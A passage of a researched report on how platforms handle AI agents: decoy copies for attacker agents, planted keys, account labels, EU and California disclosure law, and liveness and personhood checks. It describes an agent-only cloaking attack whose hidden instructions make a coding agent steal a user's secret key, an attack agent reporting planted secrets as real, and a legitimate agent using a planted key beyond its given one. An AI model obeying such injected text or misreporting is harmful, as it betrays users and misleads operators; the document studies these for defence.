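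ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but on the copy. This is useful when a defender can't fix a vulnerability because they don't know about it. The defence depends on confirming the attacker early, because requests go to the real service until then. On the first 40 tasks, the router took a median of six requests and 27 seconds to do this. In two of the 31 valid runs, attack code reached the real service before the router confirmed the attacker, though it did no damage.

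Roh and colleagues didn't test a router that refused confirmed clients instead of diverting them, so their results don't show that a copy protects better than a block. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, made a different comparison, using a small AI model as the attacker and a records service that leaked its real key on a debugging page. The attacker stole the records in all 20 trials. When Ghifiardi removed the leak, the attacker stole nothing in 20 trials. Ghifiardi then put a planted key where the leak had been and cut off any client that used it. The attacker again stole nothing, and the service cut it off in 19 of 20 trials.

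The planted key therefore helped detect the attacker, but fixing the weakness had already prevented the theft. Decoys can also collect other evidence. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) used them to identify the AI model behind an attack.

### What happened to harmless visitors

After each ARTEX test with decoys, Roh and colleagues sent a harmless crawler to the same application. The router treated it as normal in 115 of 117 runs and as suspect in the other two, but never sent it to the copy. Both suspect runs were on one application, whose broken links made the crawler request a series of missing pages. The router required stronger evidence before diverting a client, so the site's own faults did not cause a false positive.

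But the crawler was an easy test because it only followed links within the site and did not log in, search, upload files or use a programming interface. By the rule of three, no errors in 117 independent runs would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.5%, but these runs weren't independent because the same crawler visited most of the applications twice.

The experiment also gave the attacker and the crawler separate channels, so the router could always match each request to its client. A real site has to infer this from a login session or an IP address. Many people in an office, university or mobile network can share one address. If the router used addresses, an attack from one laptop could send everyone else in the building to the copy. If it used sessions, a customer whose agent took over halfway through a visit might be sent there with the agent.

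Anyone sent to the decoy by mistake would have stayed there, because the router never moves a client back. Roh and colleagues advise operators to expect some false positives and keep a way to release clients. But the people affected may not know they need to be released, since the decoy looks like the real service.

### Why shopping and research agents are different

An attacker eventually has to do something that a customer wouldn't, such as trying a stolen key, but a fraudster's shopping agent looks at a product, fills in an address and pays, just as an honest customer's agent does. The shop therefore can't plant a credential that only the fraudster would need. It would have to rely on fingerprints and typing patterns, which are even weaker evidence of harm than the signs that made a client merely suspect in Roh and colleagues' design, which still let those clients reach the real service.

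Every client on the attack channel was an attacker, but about five in six flagged accounts on the illustrative social network were innocent.

Fooling an agent with a decoy is a success only if its operator is an attacker. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, although it was instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In 20 of those cases it had no working attack, so its operator received a false report based only on the decoy. If a student's research agent were fooled as easily, the student would hand in an essay with invented facts.

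### A false price and a false confirmation

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a heater that one shop sells for $120 and a rival sells for $125. The first shop suspects that the visitor is an agent and sends it to a copy of its site that adds 5% to prices, as in the airline experiment. The agent sees a price of $126 and buys from the rival. The customer pays $5 more than necessary, and the first shop loses a $120 sale.

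A false order confirmation can do much more damage. Suppose the copy shows the correct price, accepts the order and returns an order number, but the shop never sends the heater. When the customer finds out on Thursday, the rival charges $150, plus $15 for express delivery, so the customer pays $45 more than the real order would have cost. If the shop had openly refused the agent on Monday, the customer would have lost only $5.

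The decoy therefore costs an honest customer $40 more than a refusal. Suppose that deceiving a real fraudster for three days saves $20 more than refusing them, because they don't immediately try again. If *p* is the probability that the agent is fraudulent, the decoy is better only when 20*p* is larger than 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above two-thirds. A shop this sure of fraud could decline the order instead, and a less certain shop could check the card with the bank.

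The shop would have trouble noticing its mistake. Its real system has no record of the order, so its staff may tell the customer that there is no order. The customer will probably blame the agent's maker. The copy may also have received a real name, address and card number, which the shop would have to protect as carefully as those in its real system.

Proposals for European law would give such a customer some protection. *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023), a set of slides about a European Law Institute project, lists protecting digital assistants from manipulation among the project's principles. The institute adopted model rules in April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Article 22 of these rules limits when an assistant's acts count as the consumer's own. The rules are recommendations to lawmakers, so they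 don't yet give the customer a claim against the shop.

### Cloaking as an attack on users

Showing different content to different visitors is called cloaking, and criminals use it too. They have long shown harmless pages to security companies' crawlers and fraudulent ones to people. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a version aimed at AI agents. A malicious site recognises an agent by its fingerprint and sends it a page hidden from human visitors, with instructions that turn the agent against its user.

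Zychlinski built a site with ordinary technical documentation for people and a different page for agents. On the agents' page, Zychlinski claimed that the agent had to authenticate itself with a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski tested the attack on a coding agent with three 2025 models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it succeeded with all of them. The agent could then deliver the documentation the user had asked for, so the user would have no reason to suspect that the key had been stolen.

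A shop that sends suspected agents to a false page uses the same two steps, fingerprinting the visitor and replacing the content. Its purpose is different, but the customer can't see that. If the customer opens the page to check what the agent reported, the shop recognises a person and shows the real price, so the customer concludes that the agent made a mistake. The methods are similar enough that *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) lists Zychlinski's agent-only web among the proposals for protecting sites from scrapers.

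Widespread use of decoys could make it harder to stop malicious sites that show agents different pages from those people see. Zychlinski suggests that security services send out test agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to make them reveal data. If respectable shops also had agent-only pages, a difference between the agent and human versions of a site would no longer be much of a warning, and the services would have to judge the content of each page. Zychlinski also advises developers to make their agents harder to distinguish from people, which may protect users from malicious sites but also makes agents harder for honest platforms to recognise. Agents that declare themselves would be the easiest to deceive, so decoys aimed at agents in general give operators a reason to hide their agents.

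### Decoys that only an illegitimate act can reach

Defenders of decoys can reply that these harms come from poor targeting. A customer looking for a heater has no reason to try an administrator's password, so a decoy behind that password should catch very few innocent people. The harmless crawler's results give this reply limited support.

The reply is weaker for users' agents, because they don't always do what their users would do. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, found the planted key, used it instead and lost access. In another test, a legitimate agent saw the planted key and didn't use it. Both tests used small models that ran on a single computer, and these few runs can't show how often a commercial agent would make the same mistake.

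Even a low rate of innocent agents using a planted key could matter. Suppose 100,000 agents visit a service, 100 of them are attackers, and the key catches 95 of the attackers, the same share as in Ghifiardi's trials. If one in a thousand of the other agents also uses the key, it catches about 100 innocent agents, slightly more than half of those caught. If only one in 100,000 does, it catches about one innocent agent, and 99% of those caught are attackers. A service could estimate its own rate by contacting the operators of known agents that had used the key.

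Ghifiardi calls the use of bait "high-signal but not conclusive" and recommends short, reversible responses. In the tests, a client that used the planted key lost access for 15 minutes, while other clients carried on as normal. An honest agent that is locked out can report the error to its user, who can try again later or buy the heater somewhere else. An honest agent sent to a convincing decoy would mistakenly tell its user that the heater was on its way.

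## Labelling automated accounts

A social network that suspects an account of being automated can say so on the account's profile instead of hiding its posts. The owner can then object, and readers can decide how far to trust the account. The label could help readers because most people in one study of 1,000 could not tell a bot's posts from a person's, according to *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill on bots by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

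The reliability of a label depends on who applied it. Operators who label their own accounts are usually telling the truth, but operators who want to deceive people leave the label off. A platform can label those accounts itself, but it will also mislabel some human-run accounts as automated.

### Who applies the label

| Who applies it | What a reader learns | How it goes wrong | Who is to blame |
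|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | The operator says that software runs the account | Deceptive operators leave it off | The operator |
| The platform, after the operator registers | The platform knows about the account and has accepted the operator's description of it | The description is false, or the software later does something else | The operator, and the platform if it checked carelessly |
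| The platform, on suspicion | A detector found signs of automation | The account belongs to a person | The platform |

Readers can generally believe an operator who labels an account as automated, because few people gain anything by pretending to be software. The label is not evidence that the account is harmless, since a spammer can apply it too.

The English Wikipedia registers bots before it marks them. An operator describes the bot's task, a group of volunteers approves a trial, and a successful bot receives a flag that marks its edits in the list of recent changes. Reddit's App label also marks permitted automation. Readers learn more from registration than from an operator's own label, because someone else has looked at the bot's purpose. Technical proof of who runs the software still requires cryptographic identification.

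### X's label for automated accounts

X relies on operators to label their own automated accounts. Its rules require these accounts to display a label and stay connected to a managing account run by a person, according to *About automated account labels*. The operator turns the label on in the settings and selects the managing account. The profile then shows the word "Automated" and the managing account's name, so readers know whom to complain to.

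X does little to check the label. According to Ayrshare's *Twitter Launches "Automated" Label for Bots*, Twitter said when it launched the label that it would not audit the accounts that adopted it and would wait for users to report violations. X's list of profile labels still describes the label as "currently in testing", although X's automation rules make it compulsory.

X's label for automated accounts suits a bot that posts earthquake warnings better than it suits a personal agent. X defines automated accounts as ones that act through its programming interface, which leaves out an agent that posts through a browser. X also tells readers that a labelled account is not run by a human. If someone writes most of their own posts and has an agent publish their holiday photographs, that is wrong for most of the account's posts. Labelling individual posts would be more accurate.

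### Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label

Instagram asks owners to label their own profiles and penalises those it suspects of failing to do so. In May 2026 it began testing an optional "AI creator" label that did not affect recommendations (MediaPost, *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*). On August 31 it announced that it was renaming the label "AI-generated profile" and would limit the reach of profiles that should have it but don't (TechRepublic, *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*, 2026).

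Instagram's label covers profiles that feature a person who "was generated or substantially created with AI". Someone who only uses AI tools to make posts doesn't need it. Owners who apply the label keep their normal reach. If Instagram detects such a profile without the label, it notifies the owner and stops recommending the profile in places such as Reels and Explore. The account stays active, but an influencer who depends on recommendations will struggle to find new followers.

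Instagram acknowledges that its detection may make mistakes. The account owner can check the decision on the Account Status page and get recommendations back by applying the label or winning an appeal. Detection was due to start in the weeks after the announcement, so the policy has had only a short trial.

A real person whom Instagram has wrongly flagged, such as a model with heavily retouched photographs, could appeal and wait, or apply a false label and recover her reach. If many people in her position chose the label, it would become less accurate and Instagram would receive fewer appeals. Appealing may not seem worthwhile. LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* describes a study of pole dancers who had used Account Status to deal with earlier restrictions, and concludes that the tool "appears merely performative". Pole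 dancers run into Instagram's nudity rules more than most users, so their experience may be worse than average.

The label also doesn't show whether software runs the account. A person who invents a model must use the label even if they type every caption by hand, while an AI agent that runs a recipe account with no human face on it need not. TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026) criticizes the policy for leaving out the many accounts that publish AI content all day. A missing label doesn't mean that a person is posting, though readers can easily make that mistake.

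### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta, which owns Instagram, had already learned how badly a label can go wrong when its wording claims more than the evidence supports.

The label originated in a case about an altered video of President Biden, which Meta had left up. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, agreed that the video broke no rule but recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it. Meta began labelling far more images, video and audio in May 2024, according to its *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Meta added the label when uploaders said they had used AI or when it detected standard indicators of AI in an image file.

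Photographers complained that Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. An editing program can leave an AI indicator in a file after a small correction, so the indicator was good evidence that someone had used an AI tool, but not that AI had made the picture. Meta renamed the label "AI info".

Under the current policy, the label is visible on content that Meta believes AI generated. If AI only edited the content, the label is in the post's menu, where fewer people will see it, according to TechSpot. Meta requires users to label realistic AI-made video and audio, and may penalise those who don't, but it has no such requirement for images. Meta admits that people can remove the technical indicators, so deliberate fakes can go unlabelled while honest photographers who don't know about the indicators have their work labelled.

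YouTube also labels AI content that it detects, even when the uploader does not disclose it, according to Creator Stack's *Instagram's AI Creator Label*. Like "AI info", this label describes a piece of content. It does not show whether an AI agent posted it, since people can post generated videos and agents can post genuine photographs.

The new name "AI info" is harder to call false, but it tells readers less unless they click on it, which they almost never do. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed the label more than 380 billion times and recorded about 26 million actions on it, such as clicking to learn more, or roughly one action for every 15,000 views. Instagram's rate was about the same. Some people will have clicked once and remembered what the label means, so the rate understates how many people understand it. Even so, a platform can't rely on a click-through explanation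 to correct a misleading label.

### How labels change trust and engagement

Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* cites preliminary research by the company's researchers, who found that people trusted content more when they knew who was sharing it, starting with whether the account was human or automated. Twitter was promoting its own label at the time. The finding is plausible for an earthquake bot with a named owner, because readers lose nothing by learning that software sends the warnings.

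Disclosing automation can greatly reduce an operator's sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers, but purchases fell by about 80% when the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine. A phone call is different from a social media profile, and people have since become used to AI, so the drop might be smaller now. Still, a platform that relies on operators to label their own accounts is asking some of them to give up a lot of revenue.

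Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) reports an experiment in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain were shown headlines. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Labelling a headline "False" had three times as large an effect. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision, a misunderstanding similar to the one photographers complained about.

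Labelling some items can affect how people judge the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, published in 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed true and false news headlines to 5,271 people, some of whom saw warnings on some of the false ones. People who saw warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in which headlines people would consider sharing. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared, probably because readers could no longer assume that someone had checked every unmarked headline.

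The experiments tested headlines, not accounts, so they don't establish that an unlabelled account seems more human when others have labels. Readers might still reasonably infer that it is more likely to be human, and they would be partly right. Suppose that on the illustrative network, 10,000 of the 15,000 harmless agents label themselves and none of the 5,000 harmful ones do. Agents then run about 1% of the unlabelled accounts, down from 2% of all accounts. But the share run by harmful agents rises slightly, from 0.5% to 0.505%, because all the labelled accounts were harmless. Readers would therefore be wrong to be less careful around unlabelled accounts.

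### Labels that say an account "may be automated"

A platform that isn't sure whether an account is automated could label it "may be automated". On the illustrative network, the label "automated" would be false for the 9,800 people whom the detector wrongly flags. The hedged label would avoid this error, but only because it is true of every account.

Readers can't tell from the word "may" how likely an account is to be automated. On this network, about 66% of the labelled accounts would be agents, but where agents are rarer, most accounts with the same label could belong to people. The platform could print the percentage, but it would have to keep checking random samples of labelled accounts to know it.

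Readers may also ignore the "may" in "may be automated". The participants in Altay and Gilardi's experiments read more into an AI label than it stated, and Meta's click rate suggests that few people would open an explanation of the doubt. If readers take the label to mean "bot", its cautious wording protects the platform from being accused of lying but does little for the person whose account is labelled.

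When a platform wrongly labels a person as automated, their customers and friends can all see the label, whereas a request for verification is private. Android Central's *Is it AI?* mentions an Instagram glitch that wrongly called users' friends AI in messages. A glitch like that is soon over and affects people more or less at random, but a seller whom a detector repeatedly flags for using dictation could lose buyers every week.

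Under the threshold formula, labelling accounts that are 66% likely to be automated is worthwhile only if the harm a false label does to a person is less than about 1.9 times the harm a correct label prevents by warning readers about an agent. That may well be true for an anonymous account that posts about football, but it probably isn't for someone who makes a living on the platform.

A platform could instead publish what it has observed, such as "this account posted 900 times yesterday" or "this account posts through a scheduling tool". The owner can check such a statement, and a newspaper that uses a scheduling tool has no reason to be embarrassed by it. But these statements also show operators what the platform monitors, and an operator can easily cut 900 posts to 90. When a platform can't safely publish its evidence, privately asking the owner to label or explain the account does less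 damage than guessing in public.

### Disclosure duties in the EU

The main European duties to disclose AI, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, have applied since August 2, 2026. A law that took effect a few days earlier postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI but did not change the substance of these duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

The first duty falls on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. If a system is meant to interact directly with people, its provider must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty covers agents as well as chatbots, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* reports that the Commission's guidelines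 give bots on social networks as an example.

Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, so platforms should start to see more marked files, though people can still remove some of the marks.

Deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system, have other duties. They must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written text on matters of public interest. Addleshaw Goddard explains that someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity doesn't count as a deployer.

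If a buyer's AI agent messages a seller on a marketplace about a bicycle, Article 50 requires the company that makes the agent to design it so that the seller knows it is AI. The buyer has no duty under Article 50 because they are shopping for personal reasons. The marketplace has none either, even if it strongly suspects that software wrote the message, because it neither made nor used the agent. The marketplace's position would be different if it offered the agent itself, as Meta does with Muse.

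### Disclosure duties in California

California's bot law, which has applied since July 2019, is much narrower. As reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 17940*, it prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, if the aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

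The law places the duty on the person using the bot and defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. An account that its owner shares with an agent may therefore fall outside the law. An agent that hides what it is but describes a product truthfully may also fall outside it, because the law requires an intent to deceive people about the content as well as about the agent's identity.

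The law places no duty on platforms. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an early draft would have required them to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly and send regular reports to the state's attorney general. In 2025, AB 410 proposed that all bots disclose themselves, whatever their purpose. The bill would also have deleted the sentence that exempts platforms, but the Assembly committee understood the deletion to cover bots that a platform runs itself. The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2, and a Senate committee held it in August 2025.

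California passed a law on customer-service chatbots in September 2026. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable customer would otherwise be misled. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) lists penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A large shop therefore has to identify its chatbot to a customer who uses an AI agent, but the law does not require the customer to identify the agent to the shop.

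From January 1, 2027, California will also place duties on platforms that host content concerning provenance data, the information in a file about where it came from, according to Ungovr's list of the state's AI laws. These duties will cover marked images, but platforms can still choose whether to label an account that merely behaves like software.

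## Asking an account to prove a person is behind it

A platform can privately ask an account to prove that a person is behind it, instead of publicly labelling it "may be automated". Reddit announced such checks in March 2026, and X added them in October. Both platforms check only accounts that look automated, so most users never face a check.

Passing a check doesn't prove that a person runs the account. A fingerprint can show that someone touched a phone, but not that they wrote the account's earlier posts. Anyone who passes can also hand the account to an AI agent right afterward.

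### Reddit's policy of March 2026

Social Media Today reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised human verification after undisclosed AI accounts proved more persuasive than people in arguments on the site. Huffman published the detailed policy on March 25, 2026. Its four parts cover permitted bots, harmful bots, accounts that Reddit can't classify, and user reports (PPC Land, 2026).

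Permitted bots carry an App label, which developers get by registering their software. The label used to appear only on what an app posted, but since March 31 it has also appeared on account profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bot activity* (2026). Like X's label, it doesn't work well for accounts shared by a person and a program. A moderator who writes every comment by hand might still get the label for running a script that does repetitive chores.

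Reddit removes harmful bots without giving the accounts a chance to prove a person is behind them. It removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts, and did so long before the new policy. If one removal in a thousand were a mistake, Reddit would wrongly remove 100 accounts a day.

The human check is for accounts that look automated but that Reddit hasn't confirmed as bots, including agents that use the site through a browser without registering. Posting unusually fast can trigger a check, according to Biometric Update. Huffman says checks will be rare and that Reddit may restrict accounts that don't pass. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit started with passkeys and Apple's face recognition, Face ID, and is considering World ID, a credential based on an eye scan.

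Reddit would ask for a government document only where the law requires it. Huffman calls this option "the least secure, least private, and least preferred". Age-verification laws in Britain, Australia and some American states may require it, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

Reddit will also make it easier to report suspected bots and will consider comments that accuse someone of being one. A group that dislikes a user's opinions could therefore try to trigger a check by making many accusations against the user.

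Reddit's policy doesn't ban posts written with AI, though individual communities can set stricter rules. Huffman calls AI writing annoying but expects it to be part of how people communicate. Under the policy, a person may ask a chatbot for 20 comments and paste them in. If an agent posts the same 20 comments and its owner passes the check, the activity looks almost the same to Reddit.

### X's liveness checks of October 2026

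Liveness detection tries to establish that a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor and not, for example, to a photograph (Rijo, *Explaining liveness detection*, 2026). X may ask for a check if its systems flag an account for "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to the company's help page, as reported in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026).

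The account holder can submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader. X also plans to let people wave a hand in front of the camera. Hutchinson (2026) suggests in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that this could be less intrusive. A video of a hand reveals less than a video of a face, but it gives X less to compare with any later check, and people who can't move their hands can't use it.

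Under its general rules, X can lock an account until the owner completes a challenge, such as giving a phone number, and it removes the account from follower counts, reposts and likes in the meantime. If X treats liveness checks the same way, it could remove the accounts of people who fail or refuse a check, and also of people who miss one because they are away for a fortnight.

The checks give flagged people a chance to respond, which X's earlier enforcement may not have done. In February 2026, X's Nikita Bier warned that X could suspend an account if no human was tapping on the screen. PiunikaWeb later described a wave of complaints about vague suspension notices and instantly rejected appeals. One user with 249,000 followers said X had kept their account suspended for more than four months. These complaints don't show how many of the suspensions were mistakes.

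### What each method proves

| Method | What passing shows | Can one person pass for many accounts? | What the person reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | The visitor did something that the test accepts as human | Yes | Browser and behaviour data |
| Passkey | The account holder controls a secret key | Yes | Nothing about their identity |
| Device biometrics | A face or finger matched one stored on the device | Yes | Only that there was a match |
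| Selfie video | A live face was probably in front of the camera | Yes, unless the platform compares faces | Their face |
| Identity document with selfie | Someone who resembles the photo used an apparently genuine document | Not if the platform allows one account per document | Usually name, birth date and face |
| World ID | The holder controls a credential that the issuer gives each person only once | Not if the platform allows one account per credential | Eye images to the scanner, a pseudonym to the platform |

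A CAPTCHA is the weakest of these checks, since some AI agents already pass them.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device or password manager keeps the secret key, and the platform stores the public one. To check the account, the platform sends a random number, the device signs it with the secret key, and the platform verifies the signature with the public key. The device normally asks for a fingerprint, a face or a PIN before it signs, so a passkey is some evidence that a person is present. But the platform sees only the signature, so an operator can write software that holds the key and signs without a person's involvement, unless the platform accepts only keys from hardware it trusts.

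Face ID and Touch ID provide better evidence that a person is present. In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026), Huffman says they require someone to touch or look at something, which "gets you pretty far". But the platform doesn't learn whose face or finger it was, so if each check took ten seconds, one person with a phone could pass the check for 1,000 accounts in less than three hours. A platform could limit accounts per device, but that would also affect families who share one.

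Selfie checks estimate a probability, so the platform has to set a threshold for them too. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* describes a commercial service that returns a confidence score and leaves the customer to decide what score is high enough.

A selfie can prove more if the platform has something to compare it with. According to *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*, Meta sometimes compares a selfie with a user's profile photos to check whether the person trying to get into the account is its owner. Tinder's *FAQ Mandatory Liveness Check* says the dating app deletes the video selfie promptly but turns the face into a number and compares it with those from other accounts. This makes it harder for one person to verify many profiles, but it requires Tinder to keep data derived from its users' faces.

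A platform can also use selfies to mark people it doesn't suspect. In July 2026, Meta introduced a badge for real people on Facebook who verify themselves with a selfie (Smith, 2026, *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*). A badge is no better evidence of who writes the posts than a check is.

None of these methods shows who will use the account later. FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ* explains that the gaming platform introduced repeat checks partly because people were buying already verified profiles. When FACEIT's systems flag an account, the player has to show that they are the person who originally verified it. This helps against resale, but a seller who stays in touch with the buyer can take the second selfie. Repeat checks also don't stop an owner from passing each check themselves and letting an agent write everything between checks.

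### How a personhood credential works

Device biometrics reveal little about a person, but the same person can pass the check for any number of accounts. Platforms can limit the number of accounts by asking for identity documents, but these reveal who the person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit accounts without revealing identity. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder can prove to a platform that they have one without saying who they are, and uses a different pseudonym on each platform.

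Suppose a city office issues the credentials. A resident shows a passport there, and the office checks that this resident hasn't already received a credential. The resident's phone creates a secret key, *k*, and a matching public key, and sends only the public key to the office, which adds it to a list of valid keys.

Later, a social network flags the resident's account and asks for proof of a person. In one common design, the phone computes a pseudonym:

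*P* = *H*(*k*, name of the network)

The function *H* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so the network can't work out *k* from *P*. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that *k* matches one of the public keys on the office's list, and that the phone used *k* to compute *P*. The network doesn't learn which public key *k* matches.

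If the resident tries to open a second account on the network, the phone produces the same *P*, so the network can refuse the account. On a dating site, the phone produces a different pseudonym. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can link the two pseudonyms, even if the network, the dating site and the city office share their records. The credential can't hide other clues, though, such as a username or photo that the resident uses on both sites.

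World ID, from Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity, is the best-known attempt to build such a credential. A device called an Orb photographs a person's eyes and turns the iris pattern into a code. The system checks that nobody has enrolled with the same iris before, then stores the credential on the person's phone. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World launched tools for banks in October 2026 that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents.

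### Exclusion, issuer power and lending

The first objection to personhood credentials is that some people won't be able to get one. They may have no passport, no suitable phone or no office nearby, and if every large platform asked for a credential, they would lose access to much of the internet at once. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence, so that someone without a passport could use another issuer. But if a platform accepts five issuers that don't compare records, one person can hold five accounts. That still seems acceptable, because an operator who wants 1,000 accounts would need at least 200 people.

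An issuer also gains a lot of power. The design prevents it from tracking people across the internet, but it can still refuse someone a credential, cancel one, or create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues again recommend several issuers and outside checks on their power. A public list of keys would also help, since anyone could notice if a city of 300,000 people had 400,000 credentials, though it wouldn't reveal a few hundred false ones.

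Biometric issuers pose another problem, because a person can replace a stolen password but not an iris. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting personal data in the country while it examined complaints, including claims that the company had scanned minors and that people couldn't withdraw their consent. The cryptography doesn't resolve these complaints, because they concern what happens at the scanner.

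People can also sell or lend their credentials to someone who runs agents. Adler and colleagues accept this and rely mainly on the limit per person. They also suggest making credentials expire so that holders have to verify themselves again. FACEIT's experience suggests that a market in credentials would appear. If people sold theirs for $20, an operator would pay $20,000 for 1,000 accounts and another $20 for each banned account it replaced. Most spammers could not afford that, but a well-funded influence campaign might be able to.

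The limit also makes mistakes worse. Today, a wrongly banned user can usually open another account, but they can't come back if the platform bans the pseudonym derived from their only credential. In the threshold formula, the credential raises both *B* and *C*. A platform that adopts one therefore needs better evidence before banning anyone permanently, or should let bans expire.

### What checks cost innocent users

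Checks vary widely in how often they wrongly reject people. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) reports that iProov, a company that sells face checks, recorded a false rejection rate of 0.14% in a 2024 laboratory certification test. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products, which compare a selfie with an identity document, on 3,991 people. One product wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine users, at similar rates across demographic groups. Another rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others.

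On the illustrative network, the detector flags 9,800 people as agents. A face check with the laboratory rate would reject about 14 of them, and a document check with the 10.5% rate would reject about 1,030. The two rates come from tests of different things, but a platform shouldn't assume its own users will pass as often as iProov's volunteers did.

Letting people try again helps some of them. Anthropic, which also asks some users for identity documents, lists blurry photos and expired documents among the reasons for failure and says that retaking the photo or using a different document solves most cases. If each attempt had an independent 10.5% chance of failing, only about 11 of the 9,800 people would fail three times in a row. But the attempts aren't independent, because someone whose face the camera can't read may fail every time.

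Che describes such cases among acid attack survivors, people with craniofacial conditions and people recovering from surgery. Some liveness checks require the user to blink, which not everyone can do. In 2025 the Supreme Court of India ordered alternatives to blink-based checks. In a survey of adults with facial differences, 58% of those who had tried passport gates at airports said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. Passport gates differ from selfie checks, but both depend on a camera accepting the face. iProov's certificate gives no separate result for people with facial differences.

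Brown (2026), in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, points out that a very accurate system is still inaccessible if someone can't provide a usable sample or recover from a failure without help. Letting users choose between a selfie and a fingerprint, as X does, is therefore valuable in itself, at least for users whose devices have a fingerprint reader. Passkeys avoid the camera but lock some people out in other ways. Whittaker (2025), in *Elon Musk’s X botched its security key switchover, locking users out*, reports that when X asked people who used passkeys or security keys to register them again under its new web address in 2025, some got stuck in endless loops or lost access.

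Rejection rates also leave out people who never try the check. Several Reddit users told Huffman that they would leave if the site made identity checks compulsory. Such threats are a poor guide to what people will do, but even a modest drop-out rate would matter. If 5% of the wrongly flagged people on the illustrative network gave up, the network would lose 490 of them, 35 times as many as the laboratory rate would reject. A platform can measure its drop-out rate by recording how many people open, start and finish the check, and by contacting some of those who stopped.

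Passing a check doesn't always get an account restored either. PPC Land describes a person whom Instagram wrongly flagged as automated. She sent in video recordings of herself, but Instagram didn't restore her account, and she found no human to appeal to.

The data people hand over can also leak. A 2024 version of X's *ID Verification Policy & Privacy* says its contractor, Au10tix, deletes images of documents within 72 hours and that the extracted data is kept for 30 days. That June, 404 Media reported that Au10tix had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year, which could have given hackers access to identity documents. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach at a customer-service contractor that may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users. The contractor used the documents to review age appeals, so some of these users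 had probably sent one only because Discord had misjudged their age.

A platform can reduce its exposure by keeping only the result of a check. For Reddit's age checks in Britain, the verification company Persona holds the photo or document for up to seven days, and Reddit keeps only the user's verification status and birth date, according to the FIDO Alliance. This protects users if someone breaks into Reddit, but they still have to trust Persona.

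### Asking for a responsible person instead

A check that only humans can pass works badly on a platform that allows agents. Suppose a marketplace lets its customers use AI assistants, and a customer asks one to find a second-hand bicycle. The assistant messages six sellers within a minute, and the marketplace asks it to prove that it is human. If the assistant answers honestly, it fails and the customer can't buy the bicycle, though neither has broken a rule. If the customer passes the check with a fingerprint instead, the marketplace records the account as human, even though the assistant then goes back to messaging sellers.

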